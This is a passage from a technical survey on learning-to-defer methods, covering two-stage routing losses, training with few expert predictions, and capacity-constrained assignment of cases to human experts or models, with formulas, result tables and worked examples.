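| Model alone | 91.0 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| PiCCE | 85.8 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 | 82.7 | 78.3 |
| 2025 loss, $\Psi(t)=1-t$ | 70.3 | 70.3 | 70.3 |

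The gain over the model alone is about one point, but the other methods in the table fall well below it. With the 2025 loss, the model's own accuracy was close to the 10% expected from random guessing, so the system must have deferred nearly everything.

Montreuil and colleagues also used CIFAR-10H, which contains labels from real people for the same kind of photograph. Their method had the highest system accuracy with 5, 10 and 20 annotators. Under the asymmetric softmax, the model's accuracy fell from 89.0% with 5 annotators to 47.0% with 20. On a third data set of forest types, the experts were five trained models. The system was 93.4% accurate, compared with 92.9% for a model trained alone. But the model inside the system was 94.1% accurate on all cases, so the system would have been more accurate if it had never deferred.

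### Routing around a fixed model

All these losses train the model and the router together. Mao and colleagues, in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, point out that retraining a large language model could take weeks or months. They train the model $h$ first with an ordinary loss, then freeze it and train only the router. Let $s_0$ be the router's output for keeping the case. For plain errors, the cross-entropy version of the second-stage loss is

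$$-\mathbf{1}[h(x)=y]\,\log s_0-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf{1}[m_j=y]\,\log s_j.$$

The ideal outputs are proportional to each party's chance of being right. If the model is right 70% of the time and two experts are right 80% and 60% of the time, the outputs are 0.333, 0.381 and 0.286, and the case goes to the first expert. Identical experts still lower all the outputs, but they can't damage the model's predictions. When a new expert joins, only the router has to be retrained, and later methods are designed to avoid that retraining too.

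Mao and colleagues bound the excess system loss by the sum of two terms, one for training the model and one for training the router. In the simplest form of the bound, the model class contains the best possible classifier, so training the model separately from the router loses nothing. A simpler model trained this way can lose accuracy, as in the earlier example with two groups of cases.

They also proved realizable consistency, but only when each expert has a constant cost. That result has little bearing on deferral, because if every deferral has a positive cost, a system can reach zero loss only if its model is perfect and it never defers. In 2025, Mao and colleagues addressed costs based on the experts' errors with two-stage losses that have all three kinds of guarantee. Their result covers one fixed model and one expert, and extends to larger pools under further assumptions.

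The 2023 experiments used larger neural networks, not people, as experts. On CIFAR-10, a small network scored 70.6% alone. Adding one, two and three larger networks raised the system's accuracy to 72.6%, 75.8% and 77.7%. With penalties of 0.30 to 0.34 per deferral, the three-expert system reached only 72.4%. The gains are measured against the small network alone, so much of the improvement may come from using the largest network often.

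### Density ratios

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* also keeps the model fixed, but handles only one expert. The method makes two weighted copies of the data. One gives more weight to cases where the model has a low loss, and the other to cases where the expert does. A case with loss $\ell$ has weight $e^{-\ell/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ controls how much an error lowers the weight. At $\gamma=0.5$, a correct answer has weight 1 and an error has weight 0.135.

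A scorer then learns to tell the two copies apart, which amounts to estimating the ratio of their average weights at each input. If the model is right 60% of the time and the expert 90%, the average weights are 0.65 and 0.91, and the model-to-expert ratio is 0.72. The system defers when this ratio is below a threshold. A threshold of 1 gives the optimal rule when the loss counts plain errors, there is no charge, and $\gamma$ is the same for both.

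Changing the deferral rate requires only a new threshold, but the consistency proof covers one charge at a time. For a positive charge, the proof also requires different values of $\gamma$ for the model and the expert. The main experiments used the same value for both and varied the threshold, so the proof doesn't cover most points on their curves.

The experts in these tests were again neural networks. On clean data, the methods performed similarly. When the training data contained label errors or rare classes, or when the expert was a specialist, the new method was usually best or second best. The two-stage loss of 2023 did very badly in a specialist test on images of skin disease. A simpler method, which predicts the difference between the expert's and the model's correctness, did best in that test and in one with rare classes, but failed in another specialist test. The paper leaves the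 case of several experts to future work.

### Asking the top k experts

A system can also send a case to several experts and combine their answers. Montreuil and colleagues extended two-stage training to the $k$ highest-ranked experts in *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* (2025). When several doctors grade one image, for example, a majority vote can help if they err independently, but not if they always give the same answer. Estimates of each expert's accuracy, such as $u_j$, cannot distinguish these two situations because they don't measure how often the experts are wrong together.

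## 2020 to 2026: training with few expert predictions

The losses described so far use every expert's prediction on every training case. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* that training needs these predictions in addition to the true labels. Collecting them takes up the expert time that deferral is meant to save. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) cite a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis on a day when he read 162 cases, compared with an average of 50. At 50 a day, each radiologist added to the system would need 1,000 working days to label 50,000 X-rays.

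Colleagues can help provide the true labels, but a particular radiologist's readings must come from that radiologist. The methods below assume that the true label $y$ is available for every case and only the expert's prediction $m$ is missing. Missing outcomes and paying experts for labels to train an AI model are separate problems.

Replacing the indicator $\mathbf{1}[m=y]$ in the 2020 loss with $p(x)$, the probability that the expert is right at $x$, doesn't change the expected loss. A training method that estimates $p(x)$ well therefore doesn't need to guess each of the expert's answers correctly.

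### Filling in the expert's errors

Mozannar and Sontag tested training with few expert predictions in 2020 on CIFAR10H, a data set with labels from about fifty crowdworkers for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They simulated an average annotator by drawing one of the recorded answers for each image. This annotator was right on 95.2% of images overall, ranging from 91.0% for cats to 97.8% for horses. They used half of the images, with expert predictions, for training and the other half for testing. The 50,000 images in the original CIFAR-10 training set had only true labels.

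They trained a network on the 5,000 annotated images to predict whether the annotator would err, used it to fill in the missing errors, and then trained with the 2020 loss on everything. An alternative version trained on the 50,000 images first and learned to defer afterwards from the 5,000. The averages over ten random splits, in per cent, were:

| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Model accuracy on kept images |
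|---|---|---|---|
| Filled-in errors | 96.3 | 51.7 | 99.2 |
| Two steps | 96.0 | 60.8 | 98.1 |
| Separate confidences | 95.1 | 79.5 | 96.1 |

The separate confidences did no better than the annotator alone. Filling in the errors gained 1.1 points over the annotator and halved the annotator's work.

The error predictor in this experiment gives a yes-or-no answer, which can distort $p(x)$. Suppose the expert is right 80% of the time on some type of image and the model 90%. A predictor that picks the more likely outcome will mark the expert as right on all of these images. Training then treats $p$ as 1, and the system defers images that the model would have classified more accurately. This may partly explain why the system with filled-in errors deferred almost half the images. Using the estimated probability as the weight in the loss would avoid the problem.

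### Joint or separate training

When few cases have expert predictions, it matters whether one trains the model and the rejector together. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, first asked how much separate training can lose when data are unlimited. They measured the complexity of a class of functions by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Let $d_h$ be this number for the model and $d_r$ for the rejector. For two classes of label, the largest possible gap in system error, $\Delta$, satisfies

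$$\frac{1}{d_h+1}\;\leq\;\Delta\;\leq\;\frac{d_r}{d_h}.$$

With $d_r=11$ and $d_h=110$, the gap lies between 0.9 and 10 percentage points. The lower limit means that, for any model class of this complexity, some combination of data and expert makes separate training at least 0.9 points worse. The upper limit is not guaranteed for a particular class, such as linear functions, because $\Delta$ refers to the most favourable classes with these dimensions. When Charusaie and colleagues enlarged the model in an experiment on CIFAR-10, the gap shrank.

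Separate training is better suited to limited expert data because it can fit the model to every case with a true label and needs expert predictions only for the rejector. Joint training in its plain form uses only the cases that have both a true label and an expert prediction. The error bounds contain a term for the model's complexity that is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. With 50,000 true labels and 500 expert predictions, this term is ten times smaller under separate training. The comparison assumes that the model class contains the best possible classifier, in which case separate training also loses little compared with joint training.

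On CIFAR-10, separate training did better than joint training when most images lacked expert predictions. Joint training improved when it started from a model trained on all the true labels, but it still did worse than separate training when expert predictions were scarcest. In the CIFAR10H experiment, a similar two-step method had outperformed the separate confidences. The two experiments used different networks and experts, so they don't show which approach needs fewer expert predictions.

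### Choosing which cases to ask about

So far the annotated cases were a random sample, but Charusaie and colleagues also studied how to choose them. Their first scheme keeps a list of all pairs of model and rejector that could still be perfect. It starts by using only the true labels to rule out every pair whose model errs on a case the rejector does not defer. It then asks the expert about cases on which the remaining rejectors disagree, and removes every rejector that would defer a case the expert got wrong.

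This works if only one perfect pair exists. If the model and the expert are both right on some group of cases, two perfect rejectors can disagree about whether to defer that group. Querying the expert on those cases rules out neither rejector, so the scheme may never stop querying.

Their second scheme, Disagreement on Disagreements, avoids this by learning the expert's errors first. It keeps a list of candidate functions that predict from $x$ whether the expert errs, and queries the expert on cases where these candidates disagree. Suppose the inputs lie on a line and the expert is right up to some unknown point and wrong beyond it. Querying the midpoint of the uncertain stretch halves it, so seven such queries locate the point to within 1% of the line's length. The scheme picks cases at random within the stretch, so it would need a few more. It then predicts whether the expert errs on each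 remaining case and trains the model and rejector together.

The number of expert predictions needed to reach a system error of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ under active learning, compared with $(1/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in the bound for randomly chosen cases. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 10% to 1% doubles the first quantity and multiplies the second by 200. Some of this improvement comes from stronger assumptions, because the active learning bound requires that a perfect pair exists and that one of the candidates predicts the expert's errors without exception. Under such assumptions, random sampling would also need far fewer predictions, on the order of $1/\varepsilon$.

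The second assumption is that $x$ alone determines whether the expert is right. If two X-rays look the same to the model, the radiologist must be right on both or wrong on both. The expert can still have information that the model lacks, as in the simulation that Charusaie and colleagues used to test the scheme. For 30% of inputs, both labels were equally likely given $x$, but the expert always knew the correct one. On the rest, the expert was always wrong. The scheme needed fewer expert predictions than random sampling in this simulation, but real experts are rarely this consistent.

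### An artificial expert

Hemmer and colleagues took the idea of filling in missing answers further by training an "expertise predictor" on the few cases the expert has labelled. It generates artificial expert predictions for the rest, and any existing deferral method can then train on the completed data. The team tested this with simulated experts on one data set and real radiologists' readings on another. A small number of expert predictions per class was enough for the combined system to beat both the model alone and the expert alone.

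Each expert needs a separate predictor, however, which doesn't help when a different doctor is on duty. Modeling the average doctor instead avoids this but ignores differences in skill. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three simulated experts who are right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, or 59% on average. The model could only guess the labels in one of three groups of cases. A system trained on the average expert deferred the same cases whichever expert was available, which was too many for the worst expert and too few for the best.

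Tailor and colleagues give the rejector a short record of the available expert, called a context set. It contains $B$ past cases with the true label and the expert's answer, which a radiologist could produce in a warm-up before a shift. A network $\gamma$ turns each case into a list of numbers, and the average describes the expert:

$$\psi_e=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\gamma(x_b,y_b,m_b).$$

The deferral score becomes $g_\perp(x,\psi_e)$, while the class scores depend only on $x$. The training loss is otherwise the 2020 loss, summed over experts, and Tailor and colleagues proved that it remains Bayes-consistent. A refined version weights the past cases by their similarity to the new one. If the new image shows a car, for example, the expert's results on earlier cars count more. They also tried a simpler approach, which trains a system on the average expert and then adjusts its parameters to the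 context set.

In the simulation with three experts, the system with context sets never deferred to the worst expert and sent all the difficult cases to the best one. Further tests used photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, with context sets of 50 cases for the first two and 140 for the third. The simulated experts were always right on a few classes and had some chance of being right on the others. Half of the experts at test time were new. The more the experts' skills differed, the more the context sets helped.

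Fifty cases spread over ten classes leave about five per class. An expert who gets three of those five right could have a true accuracy on that class anywhere from 15% to 95% (the usual 95% confidence interval). The system can narrow this range only by using what it learned about other experts, so it depends on new experts resembling earlier ones. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian statistics to build prior knowledge about experts into the system, which matters most when there are few predictions from the new expert.

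### Fewer labels from a whole population

A context set reduces the work for a new expert, but the system still needs many predictions from the experts in its training data. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) generate most of these predictions artificially, with one predictor for all experts. They first train an image network on the true labels and freeze it. A second network takes an expert's context set as input, and a third predicts whether that expert would be right on a given image.

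The predictor learns from images the expert has not labelled through FixMatch, a semi-supervised method. When the predictor is at least 95% confident about a lightly altered image, FixMatch trains it to give the same answer for a heavily distorted copy. The finished predictor then fills in the missing expert predictions. If it predicts that the expert would be right, it enters the true label, and otherwise it picks a wrong label at random.

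Ramgolam and colleagues simulated ten experts and varied the number of real labels from each, starting at two per class, or 20 per expert on CIFAR-10. They report that accuracy rapidly approached that of a system trained on every expert's true answers.

The simulated experts suited the method. Each was always right on some classes and always wrong on the others, so a yes-or-no prediction could describe each expert exactly. For a person who is right 80% of the time on some class, a well-calibrated predictor would never be 95% sure, so those cases would drop out of the semi-supervised training. The final step would then record the person as right on all of them. This is the distortion of $p(x)$ described above, and it could not appear in an experiment with these simulated experts.

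### Missing answers as unknown quantities

Nguyen and colleagues keep the uncertainty about a missing answer during training. They treat the system as a mixture of the experts and the AI model, in which a router picks one party and that party's answer determines the label. The router picks party $j$ with probability $\pi_j(x)$, and a network trained to imitate $j$ gives the probability $f_j(k\mid x)$ that $j$ answers $k$. For each training case, the choice of party, $z$, and any missing answers are unknown. The expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between estimating these unknowns and updating the networks.

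In the expectation step, $q(z=j)$ is the current probability that party $j$ was picked, and $q_j(k)$ the probability that its answer was $k$. Minimising the objective of Nguyen and colleagues over each in turn gives

$$q(z=j)\;\propto\;\pi_j(x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_k q_j(k)\log P(y\mid k)\Big),$$

$$q_j(k)\;\propto\;f_j(k\mid x)\,P(y\mid k)^{\,q(z=j)},$$

where $P(y\mid k)$ is high if $k=y$ and low otherwise. For a recorded answer, $q_j$ stays fixed on that answer. The algorithm repeats the two updates until they settle.

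The maximisation step then adjusts the networks to maximise, summed over all cases,

$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{recorded}}\log f_j(m_j\mid x)+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{missing}}\sum_k q_j(k)\log f_j(k\mid x)+\sum_j q(z=j)\log\pi_j(x).$$

The first term trains the networks that imitate the experts on real answers, the second trains them on estimated answers, and the third trains the router. The AI model counts as another decision-maker, with the true label as its recorded answer.

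In an invented case with two classes, two experts and no AI model, expert A gave a wrong answer and expert B gave none, but B's network estimates a 0.80 chance of a right answer. The router starts with equal probabilities, and $P(y\mid k)$ is 0.9 if the expert's answer matches the label and 0.1 otherwise. The updates settle at a probability of 0.89 that B was picked and 0.97 that B's answer was right. The second figure rises above 0.80 because the method assumes that the label came from the party that was picked. In practice the label would come from a laboratory test or a panel. When most of an expert's answers are missing, this assumption could make the expert look more accurate than the recorded answers justify.

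The method also controls how the work is divided. Without such control, a few accurate experts tend to receive most of the cases. One can add a penalty for missing the desired coverage, but Nguyen and colleagues found this hard to tune. With a 20% target on CIFAR-100, a penalty weight of 1 gave 0% coverage and a weight of 50 gave 100%.

Instead, they set a lower and an upper limit on each party's average share of the training cases. After the expectation step, they look for the probabilities closest to $q(z)$ that respect these limits. The solution multiplies each party's probabilities by a constant and rescales them to sum to 1:

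$$\tilde q(z=j)\;\propto\;q(z=j)\,e^{-(\lambda^u_j-\lambda^l_j)}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda^u_j$ is positive only when party $j$ reaches its upper limit, and $\lambda^l_j$ only when it reaches its lower limit. Suppose an expert's probabilities on two cases are 0.9 and 0.6, an average share of 75%, and the upper limit is 50%. A factor of about 0.27 lowers them to 0.71 and 0.29. The expert mostly keeps the first case, where the advantage was greater. The limits apply to average probabilities on the training data, so they don't prevent too many cases from reaching one expert on a busy day.

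Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100 with two simulated experts and on three medical image collections with real annotators. Overall, it matched or beat earlier methods, including two versions of the approach of Hemmer and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues deleted annotations at random to create the missing data, but in a hospital, annotations would not be missing at random if doctors had mainly read the difficult cases. On CIFAR-100, the highest deletion rate in the main comparison was 70%, which left each expert with about 15,000 labelled images, far more than the 20 labels of Ramgolam and colleagues.

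### At most one question per case

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) chooses both the case and the expert to ask. It uses two-stage training and keeps a list of routers that could still be the best. For each training case, the algorithm picks one of $J$ experts at random. It then asks that expert with a probability equal to the largest difference between any two listed routers' losses for that expert. If all the listed routers have the same loss for that expert, the algorithm doesn't ask, because the answer wouldn't help it choose between them.

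Each answer receives a weight of one over its probability of being collected. With five experts and a 40% chance of asking, that probability is 0.08 and the weight is 12.5. The weights correct for the missing answers, so the estimated loss is right on average. After $T$ cases, the surrogate loss of the chosen router, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, exceeds that of the best router in the class $R$ by at most

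$$2(J+1)\sqrt{\frac{8}{T-1}\log\frac{2T(T-1)|R|^2}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The guarantee is loose. For two experts, 2,048 candidate routers, 100,000 cases and $\delta=0.05$, it allows an excess of 0.35. For 26 experts, the limit is above 1 and says nothing.

Standard training needs $JT$ expert predictions. The expected number of questions under the new algorithm is at most

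$$4\,\theta K\Big(E^*T+O\big((J+1)\sqrt{T\log(|R|\,T/\delta)}\big)\Big).$$

Here $E^*$ is the lowest surrogate loss that any router in the class achieves. The constant $\theta$ reflects how slowly disagreement among the routers fades, and $K$ reflects how much differences in loss depend on which experts are right. The bound also assumes that at least one expert is right on every case. If $E^*$ is zero, the number of questions grows with the square root of $T$, apart from logarithmic factors, and a sharper analysis improves this to logarithmic growth.

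With the cross-entropy loss, though, $E^*$ can be close to zero only if, on almost every case, exactly one expert is right. When two experts are right, the loss before scaling cannot fall below 1.39, for the same reason as in the 2020 loss. The first term of the bound therefore grows in proportion to $T$ when experts often agree on the right answer.

On ten public data sets, DeSalvo and colleagues matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the expert predictions. For data sets with two classes and two simulated experts, their algorithm used 35% to 40% of the predictions and requested them for 70% to 80% of the cases. Asking one random expert about every case would use 50% of the predictions, so the choice of cases accounts for the smaller part of the reduction.

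*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with a stricter setting, in which the system learns while it decides real cases and sees only the result of the action it took.

### Rare cases and private information

An imitated expert reproduces the real expert's average behaviour at each $x$. In principle this does no harm, because a rejector that sees only $x$ can use nothing beyond $p(x)$. But $p(x)$ is hard to estimate when the expert's strength appears only in rare cases. Suppose a radiologist is right on 85% of ordinary X-rays and the model on 92%. In 2% of cases, a visible implant indicates that the radiologist has detailed notes on the patient. In those cases, the radiologist is right 98% of the time and the model 88%.

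A predictor that has learned only the radiologist's average accuracy estimates it at about 85% for every patient, so the system never defers. The error rate for patients with implants is then 12% instead of 2%. Overall accuracy falls by 0.2 points, which would be hard to notice in most of the experiments above.

A sample of 20 random readings has a 67% chance of containing no implant case, and a sample of 100 has a 13% chance. A few implant cases would not be enough either, because an expert with 85% accuracy gets 18 in a row right more than 5% of the time. It takes about 19 correct readings in a row to make a higher accuracy convincing, which requires about 950 random readings at a frequency of 2%. Asking about selected cases could greatly reduce this number, but a scheme based on disagreement selects implant cases only if some of its candidates treat them differently from the rest. Features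 learned from the true labels, as in the method of Ramgolam and colleagues, may also leave out the implant if it doesn't help to predict the disease.

The simulations with private information described above are easier than this. The expert had an advantage on 30% of inputs in one simulation and on one of three groups in the other, so even a small random sample would include many such cases.

If nothing in $x$ indicates which patients have notes, more expert predictions cannot help. Suppose half of the patients have notes, and the radiologist is right on 98% of those patients and 72% of the others. Even a perfect predictor using $x$ would estimate the radiologist's accuracy at 85% for every patient, so the system would assign every case to the model, which is right 92% of the time. Adding an input that records whether notes exist would let the system defer the patients with notes to the radiologist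 and raise its accuracy from 92% to 95%, provided the model is equally accurate on both groups.

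## 2021 to 2026: limits on how many cases experts can take

The optimal rule defers every case that the expert would probably decide better than the model, but experts may not have time for all of them. A penalty $c$ for each deferred case, as in earlier sections, reduces deferral, but the number of deferred cases still depends on which cases come in. A cap on the average deferral rate limits the expert's average share of cases, for example to 20%, but the expert can still get more cases on some days than on others. A hard limit sets how many cases each expert can take in a given period, such as 50 X-rays a day for one radiologist.

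### The rule under a cap

Let $\Delta(x)=P(m=y\mid x)-P(h(x)=y\mid x)$ be the expert's advantage over the model, and let $r(x)$ now be a probability of deferring, anywhere between 0 and 1. The system's accuracy is the model's accuracy plus $\mathbb{E}[r(x)\Delta(x)]$. With a cap $b$ on the deferral rate, the task is to

$$\text{maximise}\quad\mathbb{E}[r(x)\Delta(x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[r(x)]\leq b.$$

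A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\geq0$ replaces the cap with a price for each deferral:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,(\Delta(x)-\lambda)\big]+\lambda b.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $r$, so the system can again decide separately at each $x$. It defers when $\Delta(x)>\lambda$ and answers when $\Delta(x)<\lambda$. If the expert has an advantage on no more than a share $b$ of the cases, $\lambda$ is 0 and the cap has no effect. Otherwise, one raises $\lambda$ until the deferral rate falls to $b$, deferring a random selection of the cases where $\Delta(x)=\lambda$.

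No other rule that respects the cap does better. For any such rule $r'$,

$$\mathbb{E}[r'\Delta]\;\leq\;\mathbb{E}[r'(\Delta-\lambda)]+\lambda b\;\leq\;\mathbb{E}[r(\Delta-\lambda)]+\lambda b\;=\;\mathbb{E}[r\Delta].$$

The first step holds because $r'$ defers at most a share $b$ of the cases, and the second because $r$ maximises the expression in the middle. The final equality holds because $r$ defers exactly a share $b$ of the cases whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.

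The cutoff $\lambda$ is the shadow price, the gain in accuracy per unit of extra capacity. A system with a cap makes the same decisions as one with a charge of $c=\lambda$, apart from ties. If the mix of cases then changes, the deferral rate changes under a fixed charge, while $\lambda$ changes under a fixed cap. A cap is also less sensitive to poor calibration. If the system overestimates the expert's advantage by 10 points on every case, the ranking stays the same, so a system with a cap defers the same cases, while one with a fixed charge would defer too many.

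### The worked example under a cap

In the invented workload, the model alone is right on 83.5% of cases. The expert is 5 points less accurate than the model on type A (50% of cases), 15 points more accurate on type B (30%) and 2 points more accurate on type C (20%). If the expert can take only 20% of all cases, a system that defers the model's least confident cases first sends the expert only type C cases and raises overall accuracy by 0.4 points. Deferring the cases where the expert's advantage is largest sends only type B cases and raises it by 3 points.

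| Expert's capacity | Least confident first | Largest advantage first | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.7% | 85.0% | 0.15 |
| 20% | 83.9% | 86.5% | 0.15 |
| 40% | 86.9% | 88.2% | 0.02 |
| 60% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 0 |

With 1,000 cases a day and 20% capacity, the expert takes 200 cases, which prevents 4 errors under the first rule and 30 under the second. The shadow price falls from 0.15 to 0.02 at 30% capacity, when the expert has taken all of type B. It falls to zero above 50%, because the expert has no advantage on the remaining cases. The shadow price can guide staffing, since having the expert take ten more cases a day would prevent 1.5 errors at 20% capacity but only 0.2 at 40%.

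### Several constraints at once

At 20% capacity, the best rule defers a random two thirds of the type B cases. Without random choices, the system would have to treat all cases of one type alike. Type B would not fit under the cap, so the best rule would defer type C and score 83.9%. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, proved that finding the best rule without random choices is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known. Deferring each distinct input uses part of the cap and brings some gain in accuracy, so choosing which inputs to defer is a form of the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most valuable set of objects into a limited space. Random choices remove the difficulty because they allow the system to defer only some of the cases with a given input. When almost every input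 is unique, as with X-rays, each one uses very little of the cap and randomness hardly matters.

Their framework covers any constraint on an average that depends only on the system's final decisions. Let $f_k(x)$ be the probability of choosing option $k$, which is one of the classes or deferral, and $u_k(x)$ the chance that this choice is right. The task is to

$$\text{maximise}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k f_k(x)\,u_k(x)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k f_k(x)\,v_{ik}(x)\Big]\leq\delta_i\quad\text{for each constraint } i.$$

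For a cap on deferrals, $v_{ik}$ is 1 for deferral and 0 for every class. Other choices of $v$ limit the error rate on one class, the difference between two groups in how often the system gives a positive answer, or the share of unusual inputs that the model answers itself. The solution gives each constraint its own price and picks the option with the largest

$$u_k(x)-\sum_i\lambda_i\,v_{ik}(x).$$

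Charusaie and Samadi derive it from an extension of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests that detect as much as possible while limiting the rate of false alarms. The method is post-processing, since it first estimates the probabilities and then combines them.

Suppose an applicant's label is positive with probability 0.52 and the expert is right with probability 0.55. Without constraints, the system defers. If a cap on deferrals adds a penalty of 0.05 to each deferral, the value of deferring falls to 0.50 and the system answers "positive". Suppose a fairness constraint also subtracts 0.06 from each positive answer for the applicant's group. The value of answering "positive" falls to 0.46, and the value of deferring falls to 0.47 because the expert says "positive" half the time. The value of answering "negative" stays at 0.48, so the system answers "negative".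 Each constraint can change the decision, so all the penalties must be set together.

Charusaie and Samadi also point out that a fair model and a fair expert do not guarantee a fair system. On COMPAS and on ACSIncome, a data set for predicting incomes, their method kept to the constraints better than the baselines. With $n$ cases for tuning the weights on the constraints, the excess violation shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, plus a term for errors in the estimated probabilities. All the constraints apply to averages, so they don't prevent experts from being overloaded on a particular day.

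### A price for each agent

Papers on deferral have included workload limits since Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi's work of 2021, and Nguyen and colleagues control each expert's average share during training. Most of these methods learn their rules from past records. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, learn while the cases arrive. Their agents can be people or models. Each agent $j$ has a fixed target share $\alpha_j$ of the cases, and the shares add up to 1. If $\mu_j(x)$ is the agent's chance of being right, the argument with the Lagrange multiplier leads to the rule

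$$\text{choose the agent with the largest}\quad\mu_j(x)-\lambda_j.$$

This example uses the invented workload again, with the second expert from the section on several experts, who is right on 90% of type C and 70% of the rest. The first expert takes 20% of cases, the second 10% and the model 70%. The best system gives the first expert only type B and the second only type C, and scores 89.5%. With the model's price set at zero, the experts' prices are 0.15 and 0.30. An extra hour of the second expert's time is therefore worth twice as much as an extra hour of the first's, although the second expert is less accurate overall.

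The shares are targets the system must meet, not just upper limits. With only the model and the first expert, a 60% target for the expert would force the system to defer some type A cases, lowering accuracy from 88.4% to 87.9%. The expert's price would then be −0.05.

In practice, nobody knows the prices in advance. Wu and colleagues track them with a "virtual queue" for each agent, which is a running count of how far the agent is above its target and doesn't contain any waiting cases. After each case, the count changes to

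$$Q_j\;\leftarrow\;\max\big(0,\;Q_j+\mathbf{1}[\text{agent } j \text{ took the case}]-\alpha_j\big),$$

and $\eta Q_j$ serves as the agent's price, where $\eta$ is a constant. At $\alpha_j=0.2$ and $\eta=0.5$, taking one case raises an agent's price by 0.40, and each case that goes elsewhere lowers it by 0.10 until it reaches zero. The system also updates its estimate of $\mu_j$ whenever it sees whether the chosen agent was right.

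These prices fluctuate, but their average can be accurate. In a simulation with two agents and shares of 30% and 70%, the correct difference between the prices was 0.481. The queues gave an average of 0.471 over the last 500 of 5,000 cases, and the realised shares matched the targets. Wu and colleagues also proved that with two agents and $\eta=0.5$, each share is within $8/T$ of its target after $T$ cases, or 0.4 percentage points after 2,000 cases. Their accuracy guarantee is much weaker, because it allows a loss of up to $\eta$ per case compared with the best rule, in addition to the loss from learning. At $\eta=0.5$, this makes the guarantee almost uninformative. A smaller $\eta$ improves it but lets the shares drift further from their targets in the short run.

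They tested the method on eight data sets, mostly with two agents, and compared it with random assignment with the same split of cases between agents. Its error rate was lower on all eight, by 0.6 to 1.8 points on a data set about shopping coupons and by 4.8 to 10.7 points on one about bank marketing. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, the agents were two simple classifiers trained on images from different hospitals. Each classifier alone had an error rate of 31%. When each took half the cases, their combined error rate was about 23%.

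A target share can also increase errors. On the bank data, the better of the two classifiers was wrong on 9% of cases and the other on 47%. With equal shares, random assignment would be wrong on 28%, so even the largest reduction in these tests would leave an error rate above 17%. An organisation that could use the better classifier for every case would make fewer errors by doing so.

Random assignment is also a weak baseline. The results show that it helps to consider which agent suits which case, but they do not compare this approach with a rule based on one agent's confidence. Only the test on ImageNet16H, a set of distorted photographs, used a real person's labels. The agents in that test were one annotator and a neural network, and the error fell by 1.3 to 4.2 points. The test used 200 photographs, each repeated ten times, and the assignment rule used only the level of distortion in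 each one.

### Why a monthly limit differs from a daily one

Under an average cap, time the expert doesn't use on a quiet day counts as available on a busy one. Suppose 100 cases arrive each day and the expert can take 20. On half of the days, 20 cases are type A, 60 are type B and 20 are type C. On the other days, 80 are type A and 20 are type C. Over the month, the mix is the same as before.

Under a monthly cap of 20%, the best system defers 40 type B cases on each heavy day and nothing on the others. It scores 86.5%, but on heavy days it sends the expert twice as many cases as they can take. With a daily limit of 20, the system defers 20 type B cases on heavy days and 20 type C cases on light days, and scores 85.2%. The expert does the same total amount of work in both systems. An extra place on the expert's list is worth 0.15 on a heavy day and nothing on a light one, so the hospital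 could recover the lost 1.3 points by moving shifts to the heavy days. (If cases can wait until the next day, the system has to manage a waiting line, which a later section covers.)

### Fraud review with daily limits

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method for assigning cases to bank fraud analysts with hard limits on how many each can take. A batch vector records the batch, such as a working day, that each case belongs to. A capacity matrix $H$ has a row for each batch and a column for each analyst. The entry $H_{dj}$ is the number of cases that analyst $j$ can take in batch $d$, and it is zero if the analyst has the day off. The limits apply only when the system assigns cases, so the schedule can change without retraining.

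The method first trains a classifier on the true labels. It then trains one model of the whole team, which takes a case and an analyst's number as input and estimates the chance that this analyst would be right. Each training case needs a prediction from only one analyst. Let $p_{ij}$ be the estimated chance that decision-maker $j$ is right on case $i$, with $j=0$ for the classifier, and let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if $j$ receives the case and 0 otherwise. For each batch, the system solves

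$$\max_z\sum_i\sum_j p_{ij}z_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j z_{ij}=1\ \text{ for each case},\qquad\sum_i z_{ij}=H_{dj}\ \text{ for each analyst}.$$

One can also replace the second equality with "at most". Assigning the whole batch together avoids mistakes that come from assigning cases one by one. Suppose two analysts can take one case each. The first is right with probability 0.95 on case 1 and 0.90 on case 2, and the second with probability 0.90 on case 1 and 0.60 on case 2. Giving case 1 to the first analyst, who is more likely to get it right, leaves case 2 to the second, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the cases raises the expected number to 1.80.

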